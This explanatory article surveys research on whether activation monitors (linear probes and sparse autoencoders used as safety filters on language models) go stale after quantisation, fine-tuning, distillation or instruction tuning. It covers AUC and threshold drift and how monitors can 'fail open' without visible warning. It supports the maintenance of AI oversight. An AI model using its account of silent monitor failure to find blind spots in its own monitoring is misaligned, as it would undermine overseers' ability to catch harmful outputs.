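# Detecting when an activation monitor has gone stale after a model update

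## What is an activation monitor, and what does it mean for one to go stale?

An activation monitor is a small program that reads some of a large language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt or writes a reply. The monitor turns them into a signal, for instance that a request looks harmful or that a text contains personal data. This adds little to the cost of running the model, which has already computed the activations. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost. Their simplest monitors caught attempts to extract bioweapons information about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, at almost no added cost. Bakker and Louizos (2026) note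 in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that such monitors are already used on models with public users.

Developers fit a monitor to the activations of one particular model. The model's owner usually goes on to compress it, fine-tune it or replace it with a successor, and often keeps the old monitor. The monitor may no longer work after the change, so the owner needs a way to detect whether it does.

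### What a monitor reads

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it carries along a vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to that vector. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ as

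h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention module has added its part. The activation vector for one token at layer ℓ is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers up to ℓ have contributed. It is long: 4,096 numbers in the model Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B, according to Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. A single coordinate seldom has a clear meaning. Much of what researchers can recover lies in directions, that is, in weighted combinations of many coordinates, and further training can move those directions.

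### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is the simplest monitor. Its builder collects labelled examples, records the model's activations at one layer and fits a classifier whose score is a weighted sum plus an offset, w·x + b. The probe flags an input when the score reaches a threshold T. A prompt has many tokens, so the builder must also choose how to reduce their activations to one vector x. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, while *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) averages over many tokens. Builders usually also rescale each coordinate of x by its mean and spread on the training prompts. Those means and spreads are part of the monitor, so a frozen monitor, one applied unchanged to the updated model, keeps the old ones.

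Suppose a probe reads activations with three coordinates and has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), bias b = −1 and threshold T = 1.5. A prompt with activation (1.5, 0.5, 1) scores 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2, so the probe flags it. If the same prompt produces (1.2, 0.5, 0.6) after an update, the score drops to 1.2 and the probe no longer flags it. If the update had instead moved the activation to (2.5, 2.5, 1), more than four times as far, the score would still be 2, because movement perpendicular to w does not change the score.

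A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few entries of a large dictionary, usually one with many more entries than the vector has coordinates. An encoder turns the activation x into a list z of latent values, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder multiplies each active latent by its own direction and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. In the common TopK form, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out, the two steps are

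z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

TopK keeps the K largest values and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Training makes the squared distance between x and x̂ small.

A toy dictionary has four latents in three coordinates, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), no offsets, and K = 1. For the activation (3, 4, 0.2), the encoder computes 3, 4, 0.2 and 5 and keeps only the largest, 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0), which differs from the original by 0.2 in the third coordinate.

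A latent gets its description afterwards, when a researcher or another language model looks at the tokens on which it fires strongly and writes a label such as "Arabic text". The description is not part of the network, and no later step of the computation checks it. An SAE-based monitor can track a latent whose description matches what it is meant to detect, or it can use a probe trained on the latent values. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) treats SAEs as a possible improvement on plain linear probing. The interpretability company Goodfire built probes on SAE latents to find personal data for the Japanese firm Rakuten. These probes read a smaller "sidecar" model, Llama 3.1 8B, that runs beside the one producing the answers, so an update to the main model does not change the activations they read.

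### What counts as an update

An update here is any change to the model's weights or numerics that keeps its architecture.

| Update | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | The precision of the weights, and in some schemes of the activations: 8 or 4 bits per number, say, where there were 16 |
| LoRA adapter | Adds a small trained correction beside weight matrices that stay fixed |
| Merged adapter | Adds the same correction into the weight matrices themselves |
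| QLoRA | Trains the correction on top of a base model in 4-bit precision |
| Instruction tuning | Changes the weights of a text-predicting base model so that it follows instructions |
| Distillation | Changes the weights by training on text that a stronger model wrote |
| Continued training | Changes the weights by further training on more text |

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) gives the output of an adapted layer as WX + αBAX, where W is the fixed matrix, A and B are the trained matrices, and α is a scaling factor. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and an adapter of rank 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, while W holds nearly 17 million. Updates can also be combined. The experiments in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) merge an adapter into the weights and then quantise the sum.

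Duan found that fine-tuning leaves many frozen probes stale and quantisation leaves few. Duan suggests this is because fine-tuning is meant to change the model's behaviour, while quantisation is meant to preserve it.

### Three comparisons

The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful prompt, above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

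A frozen monitor is stale when it no longer does the job on the updated model that its owner validated it to do on the old one. To judge this, we need the monitor's results on both models. A third result, from a monitor trained afresh on the new model (a refit monitor), gives a reference for what is achievable there. The following invented AUCs illustrate why this third result is useful.

| Old monitor, old model | Old monitor, new model | Refit monitor, new model | Reading |
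|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Nothing lost |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | The old job still gets done, 0.06 below what a new probe would reach |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Stale, though the signal is still there to read |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.76 | Stale, and a new probe of the same kind hardly helps |

The monitor in the second row looks unchanged to anyone who checks only the first two columns. It still meets the old standard but misses inputs that a fresh probe would catch, so whether to call it stale depends partly on what its owner promised.

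Tsatsos trained probes to separate unsafe from safe prompts on four base models and applied them unchanged to successors of those models. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe had an AUC of 0.899. On the instruction-tuned successor, the frozen probe's AUC rose to 0.926, but this was still below the 0.951 that a refit probe reached. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.908 on the base model, and on its distilled successor it was 0.897 for the frozen probe and 0.930 for a refit one.

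The ceiling can rise because training often makes a property easier to read from the activations. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a refit probe for whether statements are true made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of the open model OLMo-3 than on its base version, whatever the number of training labels. With a million labels, the error on the 7-billion-parameter model also fell during pre-training, from 0.286 at an early checkpoint to 0.111 in the released base model.

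A refit probe is only a reference, because its quality depends on its training data. Tsatsos tested a frozen Qwen2.5-Math-7B probe and a refit probe on the instruction-tuned successor, using prompts from a source that neither had seen in training. The frozen probe scored higher, at about 0.763 versus 0.735.

For SAEs, the same comparison uses reconstruction error. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) defines a staleness penalty as the frozen dictionary's error on the new activations minus the error of a dictionary adapted to them. In the paper's idealised linear setting, the penalty cannot be negative because the adapted dictionary is by definition the best one available. An SAE trained in practice may not be the best one available, so the penalty could be negative.

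### Four things that can fail separately

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks positives above negatives. A deployed probe also has an operating point, the false-positive and true-positive rates at its threshold T, and Shire and Kim show that this can fail even when the ranking holds. Suppose three benign prompts score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, two harmful ones score 1.6 and 2.1, and T is 1.5. If an update adds 0.8 to every score, the ranking and AUC stay perfect, but the third benign prompt now scores 1.7 and triggers a false alarm.

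An SAE can fail in two further ways. First, its reconstruction can get worse while the relevant latent keeps firing. In the toy dictionary above, suppose the update moves the activation from (3, 4, 0.2) to (3, 4, 2). The fourth latent still has the largest value, 5, and the reconstruction is still (3, 4, 0), but it now misses about 14% of the vector's squared length, up from under 0.2%. Second, a latent's description can become wrong while its value looks normal and the reconstruction stays accurate, which is harder to spot. Suppose the fourth latent used to fire on requests for drug doses, but the fine-tuned model produces (3, 4, 0), which the SAE reconstructs exactly, at any mention of a patient. If an alarm depends on that latent crossing a threshold, ranking and operating point also apply to it, as they do to a probe.

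### A new model or new inputs

A monitor can also get worse without a model update if its inputs change. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones, even though the model was the same. Goodfire's probes for Rakuten also stayed on the same model, but they had to generalise from synthetic training examples to real ones because Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's production data.

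Telling the two causes apart requires old and new data on both the old and the new model. Tsatsos reports results for all four combinations for Llama-3.1-8B. The old data are XSTest prompts, whose safe half deliberately contains alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). The new data come from OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors that contains both toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. The figures are the AUCs of probes trained on the old model with XSTest prompts and scored on prompts held out from training.

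| | Old data (XSTest) | New data (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.889 | 0.669 |
| New model (distilled successor) | 0.870 | 0.711 |

The table's rows are models and its columns are prompt sets. The update lowered the probe's score by 0.019 on XSTest, well inside the margin of error, and raised it by 0.042 on OR-Bench. On the old model, switching from XSTest to OR-Bench lowered the score by 0.220. A team that validated the probe on XSTest before the update and measured it on OR-Bench afterwards would see the score fall from 0.889 to 0.711 and might well blame the update, even though it had raised the score on OR-Bench. Teams usually guard against this with a canary set, which is a set of held-out prompts that they run through every version of the model.

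Even stored prompts do not always keep the inputs fixed, because chat models wrap the user's text in a template, and a release can change the template along with the weights. Among the updates that Shire and Kim tested, Llama 3.1 added a default system block that Llama 3 lacked, and Qwen2.5 changed Qwen2's default system text. The old and new versions therefore received different tokens for the same user prompt, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the changed template from the effect of the new weights.

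### Why the failure is silent

When a new model has a different architecture, the monitor usually fails in an obvious way. For example, Gemma 3 activations have a different length from Gemma 2 activations, so a probe trained on Gemma 2 cannot compute a score from them. If an update keeps the architecture, the activations still have the length the monitor expects, so it produces output even if the coordinates have changed meaning. A probe still computes a weighted sum, and a TopK SAE still returns a few active latents. Duan calls this failure "invisible without remeasurement".

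A probe's confidence is a poor warning that it has gone stale. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added noise to the activations behind a toxicity classifier until its AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8. Noise pushes scores across the decision boundary at random without pulling them towards it, so wrong answers look as confident as right ones. The experiment is weak evidence about how often real updates do this, because it used no updated model and the noise was probably much larger than the 2% the paper quotes. Taken as written, the paper's Gaussian formula adds an error of 0.02 to each of roughly 900 coordinates, for a total error of about 0.6 times the vector's length.

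Live traffic alone doesn't show whether a monitor has gone stale either. If the share of flagged prompts rises from 1% to 3% in the week of an update, the scores of harmless prompts may have drifted upwards, or more people may be sending harmful ones. A steady 1% doesn't prove that the probe still works, because the share also stays the same if the probe starts to miss some harmful prompts and flag an equal number of harmless ones.

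## How often does an update stop a probe from ranking inputs correctly?

The owner needs labelled prompts, not live traffic, to tell whether a frozen probe still works. The owner runs the same set of these prompts, called a canary set, through the old and new models, scores both sets of activations with the frozen probe and compares the two AUCs. Several researchers have done this for many updates, and their estimates of how often fine-tuning stops a probe from ranking inputs correctly range from almost never to about half the time. Duan also tested quantisation and found that it seldom lowers the AUC by much.

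### Duan's benchmark

Duan ran the broadest of these tests, published in June 2026, on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes covered four properties:

- **Harmfulness:** harmful against harmless prompts from the dataset WildGuardMix.
- **Privacy:** texts that contain personal data against texts that don't.
- **Refusal:** the unsafe prompts of XSTest, which a model should refuse, against the safe ones that resemble them.
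- **High stakes:** synthetic prompts, built from templates, in which much or little depends on the answer.

Each dataset had at most 1,000 examples, and Duan kept 30% of them for testing. Every probe read the last token of a prompt in the model's chat format, at layer 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24. For each model, property and layer, Duan trained five probes on different random subsets of the training prompts, then froze them.

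The 12 updates were five kinds of quantisation, three LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged into the weights, and one QLoRA adapter. The LoRA adapters were trained to make the model follow general instructions, refuse unsafe requests and rewrite text without personal data. The QLoRA adapter was trained on the safety data. A "cell" is one probe on one updated model. All combinations would give 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, but three of the quantised formats were not available for Gemma, which leaves 2,520.

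Duan set the criteria before the full run. A cell has a big drop if its AUC falls by 0.05 or more, and it is an operational failure if its new AUC is below 0.70. Only probes with an AUC of at least 0.75 on the old model were included, and all the probes met that threshold.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
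| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Of the 840 quantised cells, 1.9% had a big drop. Duan's contrast with fine-tuning holds for any big-drop cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07. Across that range, fewer than 7% of quantised cells had a big drop, compared with more than 35% of cells for every kind of fine-tuning.

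LoRA and merged LoRA give almost the same figures because they apply the same weight change in two ways. The median difference between matched cells was zero, and the two sets of big drops overlapped by 98%, so the loss comes from the weight change, whether or not the adapter is merged. QLoRA's figure is ten percentage points worse than LoRA's, but this gap mixes the effect of the 4-bit base with the effect of the training data, because the QLoRA row has a single adapter, trained for safety, while the LoRA row averages over three.

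The evidence is also weaker than the number of cells suggests, because the five probes in each group share most of their training prompts, and all 2,520 cells come from two models, four datasets and a handful of adapters. Duan's 95% interval for LoRA, 39.8% to 47.0%, treats the cells as independent and is therefore too narrow. Duan also trained the safety adapter three times with different random seeds, and the median loss varied by at most 0.024, so a single unlucky training run does not explain the result.

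### Some properties are far more fragile than others

Failure rates differ widely between properties, which the average doesn't show. Each property has 630 cells, 210 from quantisation and 420 from fine-tuning. Only 16 of the benchmark's 768 big drops happened under quantisation, so we can roughly estimate how often each probe failed under fine-tuning alone.

| Property | Median AUC, old model | Median change | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only | AUC below 0.70, all updates |
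|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% | 28% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% | 4% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 31% | 4% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% | 0% |

The table gives ranges because the 16 drops under quantisation could belong to any of the three properties other than high stakes. The fifth column is the relevant one for an owner who fine-tunes a model. In this benchmark, privacy probes nearly always lost at least 0.05, while refusal probes seldom did.

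Part of the difference is an artefact of the scale. AUC is compressed near 1, so a probe that starts at 0.99 can lose a good deal before its AUC moves by 0.05. To see how much this matters, one can convert AUC to d′, the distance between the average scores of the two classes in units of their spread. If both classes' scores follow bell curves of equal width,

AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose an update shrinks d′ by a fifth. A probe that starts at 0.848 then falls to about 0.794, which is a big drop, while one that starts at 0.993 falls only to about 0.975. The scale does not explain everything, though. Applied to the medians in the table, the same formula gives a loss of about 31% of d′ for the privacy probe and about 8% for the refusal probe.

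Duan offers two reasons why privacy probes are so fragile. The first is that the presence of a phone number or an address is a narrow detail of the text, which the model may encode in directions along which activations vary little, so that further training easily displaces it. This is a conjecture. The second is that two of the seven fine-tuned versions had learned to rewrite texts with personal data, which may change what the probe reads. Duan's own figures are evidence against giving this second reason much weight, because in a smaller set of runs the privacy probe lost 0.13 to 0.15 under all three updates, whether they trained for privacy or for safety. The harmfulness probe fits the second reason better, since it lost only 0.017 under privacy training and fell mainly under safety training.

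AUC averages over the whole ranking, so it can also understate losses at the top, which matter most for a monitor that is allowed to flag only 1% of harmless prompts. For the high-stakes probe, the median AUC fell by 0.014, but the share of positives it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 0.117. The second figure is noisy because the test set has about 150 negatives, and 1% of those is only one or two prompts.

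Many monitors watch the model's reply as well as the prompt. Duan compared the two in 12 cells, and the probes on the reply lost more (0.082) than those on the prompt (0.030). This small sample gives no reason to think that Duan's losses occur only at the end of the prompt.

### Tsatsos's successors

Four months later, Tsatsos got a much more favourable result with larger updates than Duan's adapters. Each of four base models had two successors, the developer's own instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by training the base on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model. The table shows how the frozen XSTest probes did on all eight successors.

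| Base model | XSTest: AUC on base | Change, distilled | Change, instruction-tuned | OR-Bench: AUC on base | Change, distilled | Change, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 0.747 | −0.010 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 0.669 | +0.042 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 0.702 | +0.011 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 0.840 | −0.015 | +0.011 |

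None of the 16 changes is close to a loss of 0.05, and 11 are gains. The XSTest evaluation was fairly strict, because Tsatsos always scored a probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. The probes also held up on OR-Bench, but they were already mediocre there, and three of the four would have failed Duan's entry requirement of 0.75.

XSTest has only 450 prompts, so the estimates are quite uncertain. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the interval for the change extends down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the true interval is wider because the eight test rounds share most of their training prompts. The agreement among the four families is better evidence than any single figure. There were also losses on some topics that the averages don't show. When Tsatsos fixed the layer in advance, the probe on the distilled Llama model lost 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062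 on prompts about privacy.

A probe that mostly detects which words occur in the prompt will keep its AUC through any update that leaves those words easy to read from the activations. To test for this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone, using counts of strings of three to five characters. Model updates cannot change this classifier's score. Its AUC was 0.728 on XSTest, where the probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20, and 0.640 on OR-Bench, where their lead ranged from 0.03 for Llama to 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B. The XSTest result therefore shows that the probes still detected something beyond vocabulary after the updates. The Llama probe's stable AUC on OR-Bench is much weaker evidence of this, since the text classifier did nearly as well.

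### Why do the two studies disagree?

The two experiments differ in almost every choice that could matter.

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Harmfulness, privacy, refusal, high stakes | Unsafe against safe prompts |
| Update | Quantisation and small adapters on chat models | Distillation and instruction tuning of base models |
| Input | Chat template | Raw text |
| Token position | Last token | Average of the last 8 tokens |
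| Layer | Six fixed layers | Layer chosen on training data, with a fixed layer as a check |

**The property a probe detects** explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Of Duan's probes, the refusal probe almost always kept ranking inputs correctly after an update. It used the same XSTest prompts and the same safe and unsafe labels as Tsatsos's probes, and on this shared task the two studies nearly agree. Duan's refusal probe started at 0.993, close to the maximum score, but Tsatsos's probes started around 0.9, where a loss would have shown, so a high starting score is not the only reason for this stability.

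The property a probe detects cannot be the whole explanation, because results for harmfulness probes also vary widely between studies. Shire and Kim followed such probes through 16 updates between public models. Eleven of their 18 comparisons used WildGuardMix, the source of Duan's harmfulness prompts. The AUC changed by at most 0.006 in all 18 comparisons, while about half of Duan's harmfulness cells had a big drop after fine-tuning.

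**The kind of update** may not explain the difference in results, even though Duan used adapters and the other studies mostly used full releases. Distillation on 800,000 samples is a far heavier intervention than a rank-16 adapter, so if size were the cause, Duan's updates should have done less damage. Shire and Kim also trained rank-16 adapters, on one general and two safety datasets, and none of the nine runs made the harmfulness probe stale at its chosen layer by Duan's criteria. The worst run came close, with a loss of 0.047 in one analysis. Adapters therefore do not routinely damage probes. Duan's training data or settings may have been unusually disruptive, or chat models may react differently from the base model that Shire and Kim fine-tuned.

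Some updates change a model's activations too little to test whether a probe still ranks inputs correctly. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried successor models that had received only reinforcement learning. Their activations were almost identical to the base models', and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002.

**The choice of layer** matters somewhat. A probe at a layer chosen for high accuracy may hold up better than one at an arbitrary depth, and Duan's averages include all six depths. Shire and Kim found larger losses away from the chosen layer, up to 0.106, but only 2 of their 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer met one of Duan's criteria for failure. Tsatsos tested every layer of every model with a simpler classifier, which scores a prompt by its position along the line between the average safe and average unsafe activations. The largest loss was 0.030. Layer choice might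 add a few failures to Duan's count, but it is very unlikely to explain a failure rate of 43%.

How tightly training constrains the probe's weights has a similar, modest effect. Shire and Kim's worst loss rose from 0.106 to 0.157 when they used a common software library's default setting, which allows larger weights. But Tsatsos used the same default with only 450 prompts and saw no such losses.

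The chat template itself does not seem to harm the probe's ranking. In half of Shire and Kim's comparisons, the chat models received their templates and the probe averaged over only the user's words, and the AUC still barely changed. Tsatsos used raw text, which limits how far the results apply to deployment, because users reach an instruction-tuned model through its template.

### Where the probe reads

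That leaves **the token position**. In a chat-formatted prompt, the last token belongs to the template, and the model computes the first word of its reply from the activations there. Tsatsos's probes averaged activations over the last eight tokens of raw text, which cover most of the words in a question like "How can I kill a Python process?" If fine-tuning mainly changes how a model answers, it would probably disturb the activations at the last template token more than those in the text before it.

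Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this idea directly with a different property, whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Each prompt presented a text, asked who had written it and ended with the cue "Antwort:" ("Answer:"), without a chat template. For six base models and their post-trained versions, Laubrock trained a probe on one version and tested it on the other, in both directions. Laubrock then measured the loss in d′ compared with a probe trained and tested on the same version.

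For probes that averaged over the tokens of the text, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at every depth. For probes at the last position, the loss grew with depth and averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For a probe that starts at a d′ of 2, a loss of 0.15 lowers AUC from 0.92 to 0.90, and a loss of 1 lowers it to 0.76.

Laubrock's method made the probes look sturdier than a deployed monitor might be, for two reasons. Laubrock rescaled each model version's activations with that version's own means and spreads, whereas a frozen monitor keeps using the old version's. Many of the probes on newspaper and textbook texts also ranked nearly every pair correctly, so a small loss would not be visible. The short chat messages were a better test because they were harder, and the largest loss on them at the text positions was only 0.16.

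The same pattern appeared when Laubrock controlled the training. Laubrock trained rank-16 adapters for the base model OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations. For some adapters, Laubrock added about 2,000 examples of the authorship question, with either correct or random answers. At the text positions, the probes' d′ fell by at most 0.02, except in one case where it fell by 0.15. At the last position, the losses in the upper layers depended heavily on the training data.

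| Training data | Loss in d′ at the last position, newspaper segments | Same, textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| With authorship questions, random answers | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| With authorship questions, correct answers | 2.09 | 1.19 |

On the newspaper segments, probes started at a d′ of about 3.1, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.99. Training on ordinary conversations lowered the AUC to about 0.98, and training on the authorship question with correct answers lowered it to about 0.76. The adapter, the base model and the prompts were the same throughout. A probe at the end of the prompt is therefore much more vulnerable to an update than one on the text itself, especially if the update teaches the model to answer a question about the property the probe detects.

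This makes token position a plausible reason for Duan's losses but does not prove it. Duan's prompts did not ask the model about personal data or harmfulness, and in Laubrock's experiment ordinary conversations did little damage even at the last position. Duan's refusal probe read the same token as the other three and kept working. The privacy probe lost about as much under safety training as under privacy training, which is unexpected given Laubrock's results. Neither Duan nor Tsatsos moved the probe to another part of the prompt while holding everything else fixed. Rerunning Duan's fine-tuned models with probes that average over the user's words would show how much of the 43% is due to token position.

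Laubrock's result is still useful to an owner who has not yet built the monitor. A probe on the user's text is the safer choice if it works as well on the old model as a probe on the last token. Many monitors do not have this option, because what the model is about to do may be readable only near the reply.

### Training that changes what the model believes

In the cases so far, the right answer for each prompt stayed the same across the update. Whether a text contains a phone number, for example, doesn't depend on the model. Other monitors are meant to detect something about the model itself, such as whether it represents a statement as true, and an update can change that.

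Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained chat models on invented documents, a method for giving a model a chosen belief or habit. They fitted truth probes on the unmodified model with ordinary factual statements, then used the frozen probes to separate statements about the existence of real things from statements about fictional ones. On Qwen3-14B, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after the training, averaged over four habits. On Llama-3.3-70B, with the same method, it fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

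The loss on Qwen is larger than most of Duan's, but the probe may not be the only cause. After retraining, Qwen's answers gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. If the model now represents fictional characters as more real, a working truth probe should score them higher, and its AUC against the true labels should fall. Llama's results fit this explanation less well. Its answers also separated real from fictional things less after retraining, by 50 percentage points instead of 87, yet the probe's AUC hardly changed. The experiment does not show whether the difference comes from the model's size, its family or the way it stores such beliefs. Before calling this kind of probe stale, an owner needs to check the model's behaviour as well as the AUC.

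### Step by step through post-training and pre-training

Developers usually fine-tune a chat model first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning. Shire and Kim describe two studies, concurrent with their own, that tested frozen probes across these stages. One compared frozen probes with refit ones on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B and found that most of the gap between them had appeared by the end of the first stage. The other used OLMo-3 7B and Apertus-8B and found that frozen probes kept ranking inputs correctly. The findings are compatible, because a frozen probe can keep its old AUC while a refit one improves. They suggest that the move from a base model to its first fine-tuned version needs the most careful check.

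Das and Fioretto (2026) got a less favourable result with *NeuroFilter*, a privacy guardrail. According to Shire and Kim, probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B were less accurate at most layers when applied to its instruction-tuned version, and Das and Fioretto advised retraining after fine-tuning. Shire and Kim tested a harmfulness probe on the same pair of models, and its AUC rose slightly, from 0.909 to 0.913. The results may differ because one study probed for privacy and the other for harmfulness, given how badly Duan's privacy probes did. They may also differ because accuracy depends on a threshold and AUC does not.

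Pre-training changes the weights over a much longer period. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks that read many layers at once to predict whether a model would solve a given task, then tested these probes on later checkpoints of the same training run. On OLMo-3 7B, a probe trained on the checkpoint from step 200,000 had an AUC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the final one. On Apertus-8B, the AUC of a probe from step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 on the final checkpoint, where a newly trained probe reached 0.786. Linear probes did poorly on this task even on the checkpoint they were trained on, with an average AUC of 0.58, so the results are weak evidence of how well a linear monitor would last.

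Liu and colleagues also damaged one OLMo-3 checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights. The share of tasks it solved fell from 50% to 29%. The probe still ranked the tasks almost as well as before, with its AUC falling from 0.789 to 0.760, but it predicted a success rate of 46%.

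## Can a probe still rank correctly and yet raise the wrong number of alarms?

After an update, a probe can still rank harmful prompts above benign ones but flag far too many benign prompts, or far too few harmful ones, because the threshold T stays where the owner set it on the old model.

### Why AUC misses a shift in every score

If an update adds the same number c to every score, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the false-positive rate changes from P(S⁻ ≥ T) to P(S⁻ ≥ T − c), where S⁻ is the original score of a randomly chosen benign prompt and T is the alarm threshold. This is equivalent to lowering the threshold by c. Multiplying every score by the same positive factor also preserves the ranking and the AUC, but it can move some scores across T.

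Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of T = 2.326 flags 1% of benign prompts. Suppose an update then changes the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2. The threshold is now (2.326 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the mean, and 6.4% of benign prompts reach it. The change in mean alone would have raised the rate to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone to 2.6%. On a service that receives a million benign prompts a day, false alarms would rise from 10,000 to 64,000 a day.

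The error can also go the other way. In the table below, harmful scores start with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and each update changes harmful and benign scores in the same way.

| | Benign scores: mean, s.d. | Harmful scores: mean, s.d. | AUC | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| Scores rise and spread out | 0.5, 1.2 | 4.1, 1.2 | 0.983 | 6.4% | 93% |
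| Scores fall and bunch up | −0.5, 0.8 | 1.9, 0.8 | 0.983 | 0.02% | 30% |

The last row shows the more dangerous case. The monitor raises fewer alarms because it now misses 70% of harmful prompts, and its owner may welcome the drop.

AUC falls when an update weakens the signal, but not when it shifts every score by the same amount. Varshney (2026) simulated both effects in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. Adding a constant to every score left AUC unchanged, while accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, close to chance. Weakening the signal relative to the noise changed AUC by up to 0.13. To tell the two apart, Varshney recommends regressing the new model's scores on the old model's, since a pure shift gives a slope of 1 and a nonzero intercept. The simulation doesn't show how often real updates shift the scores.

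### Measurements on 16 public updates

Shire and Kim measured how often this happens. They trained five harmfulness probes on each old model and set T so that at most 1% of a set of benign prompts reached it. They then scored a separate set of benign prompts on the old and new models and divided the new false-positive rate by the old one. The monitor "fails closed" (blocks prompts it used to let through) if this ratio is at least 2, and "fails open" if it is 0.5 or less. They repeated the split between threshold-setting and test prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results, because with 1,000 benign prompts, only about ten determine where a 1% threshold lies.

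Phase 1 covered seven updates of base models. Two of them appear twice because Shire and Kim tested them on two datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix.

| Phase 1 update | Test prompts | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, old → new | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | Aegis | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | −0.006 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71% → 89% | −0.004 |
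| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | Aegis | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | +0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to chat | Aegis | 2.4 | 42% → 54% | +0.005 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to chat | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 70% → 80% | +0.005 |
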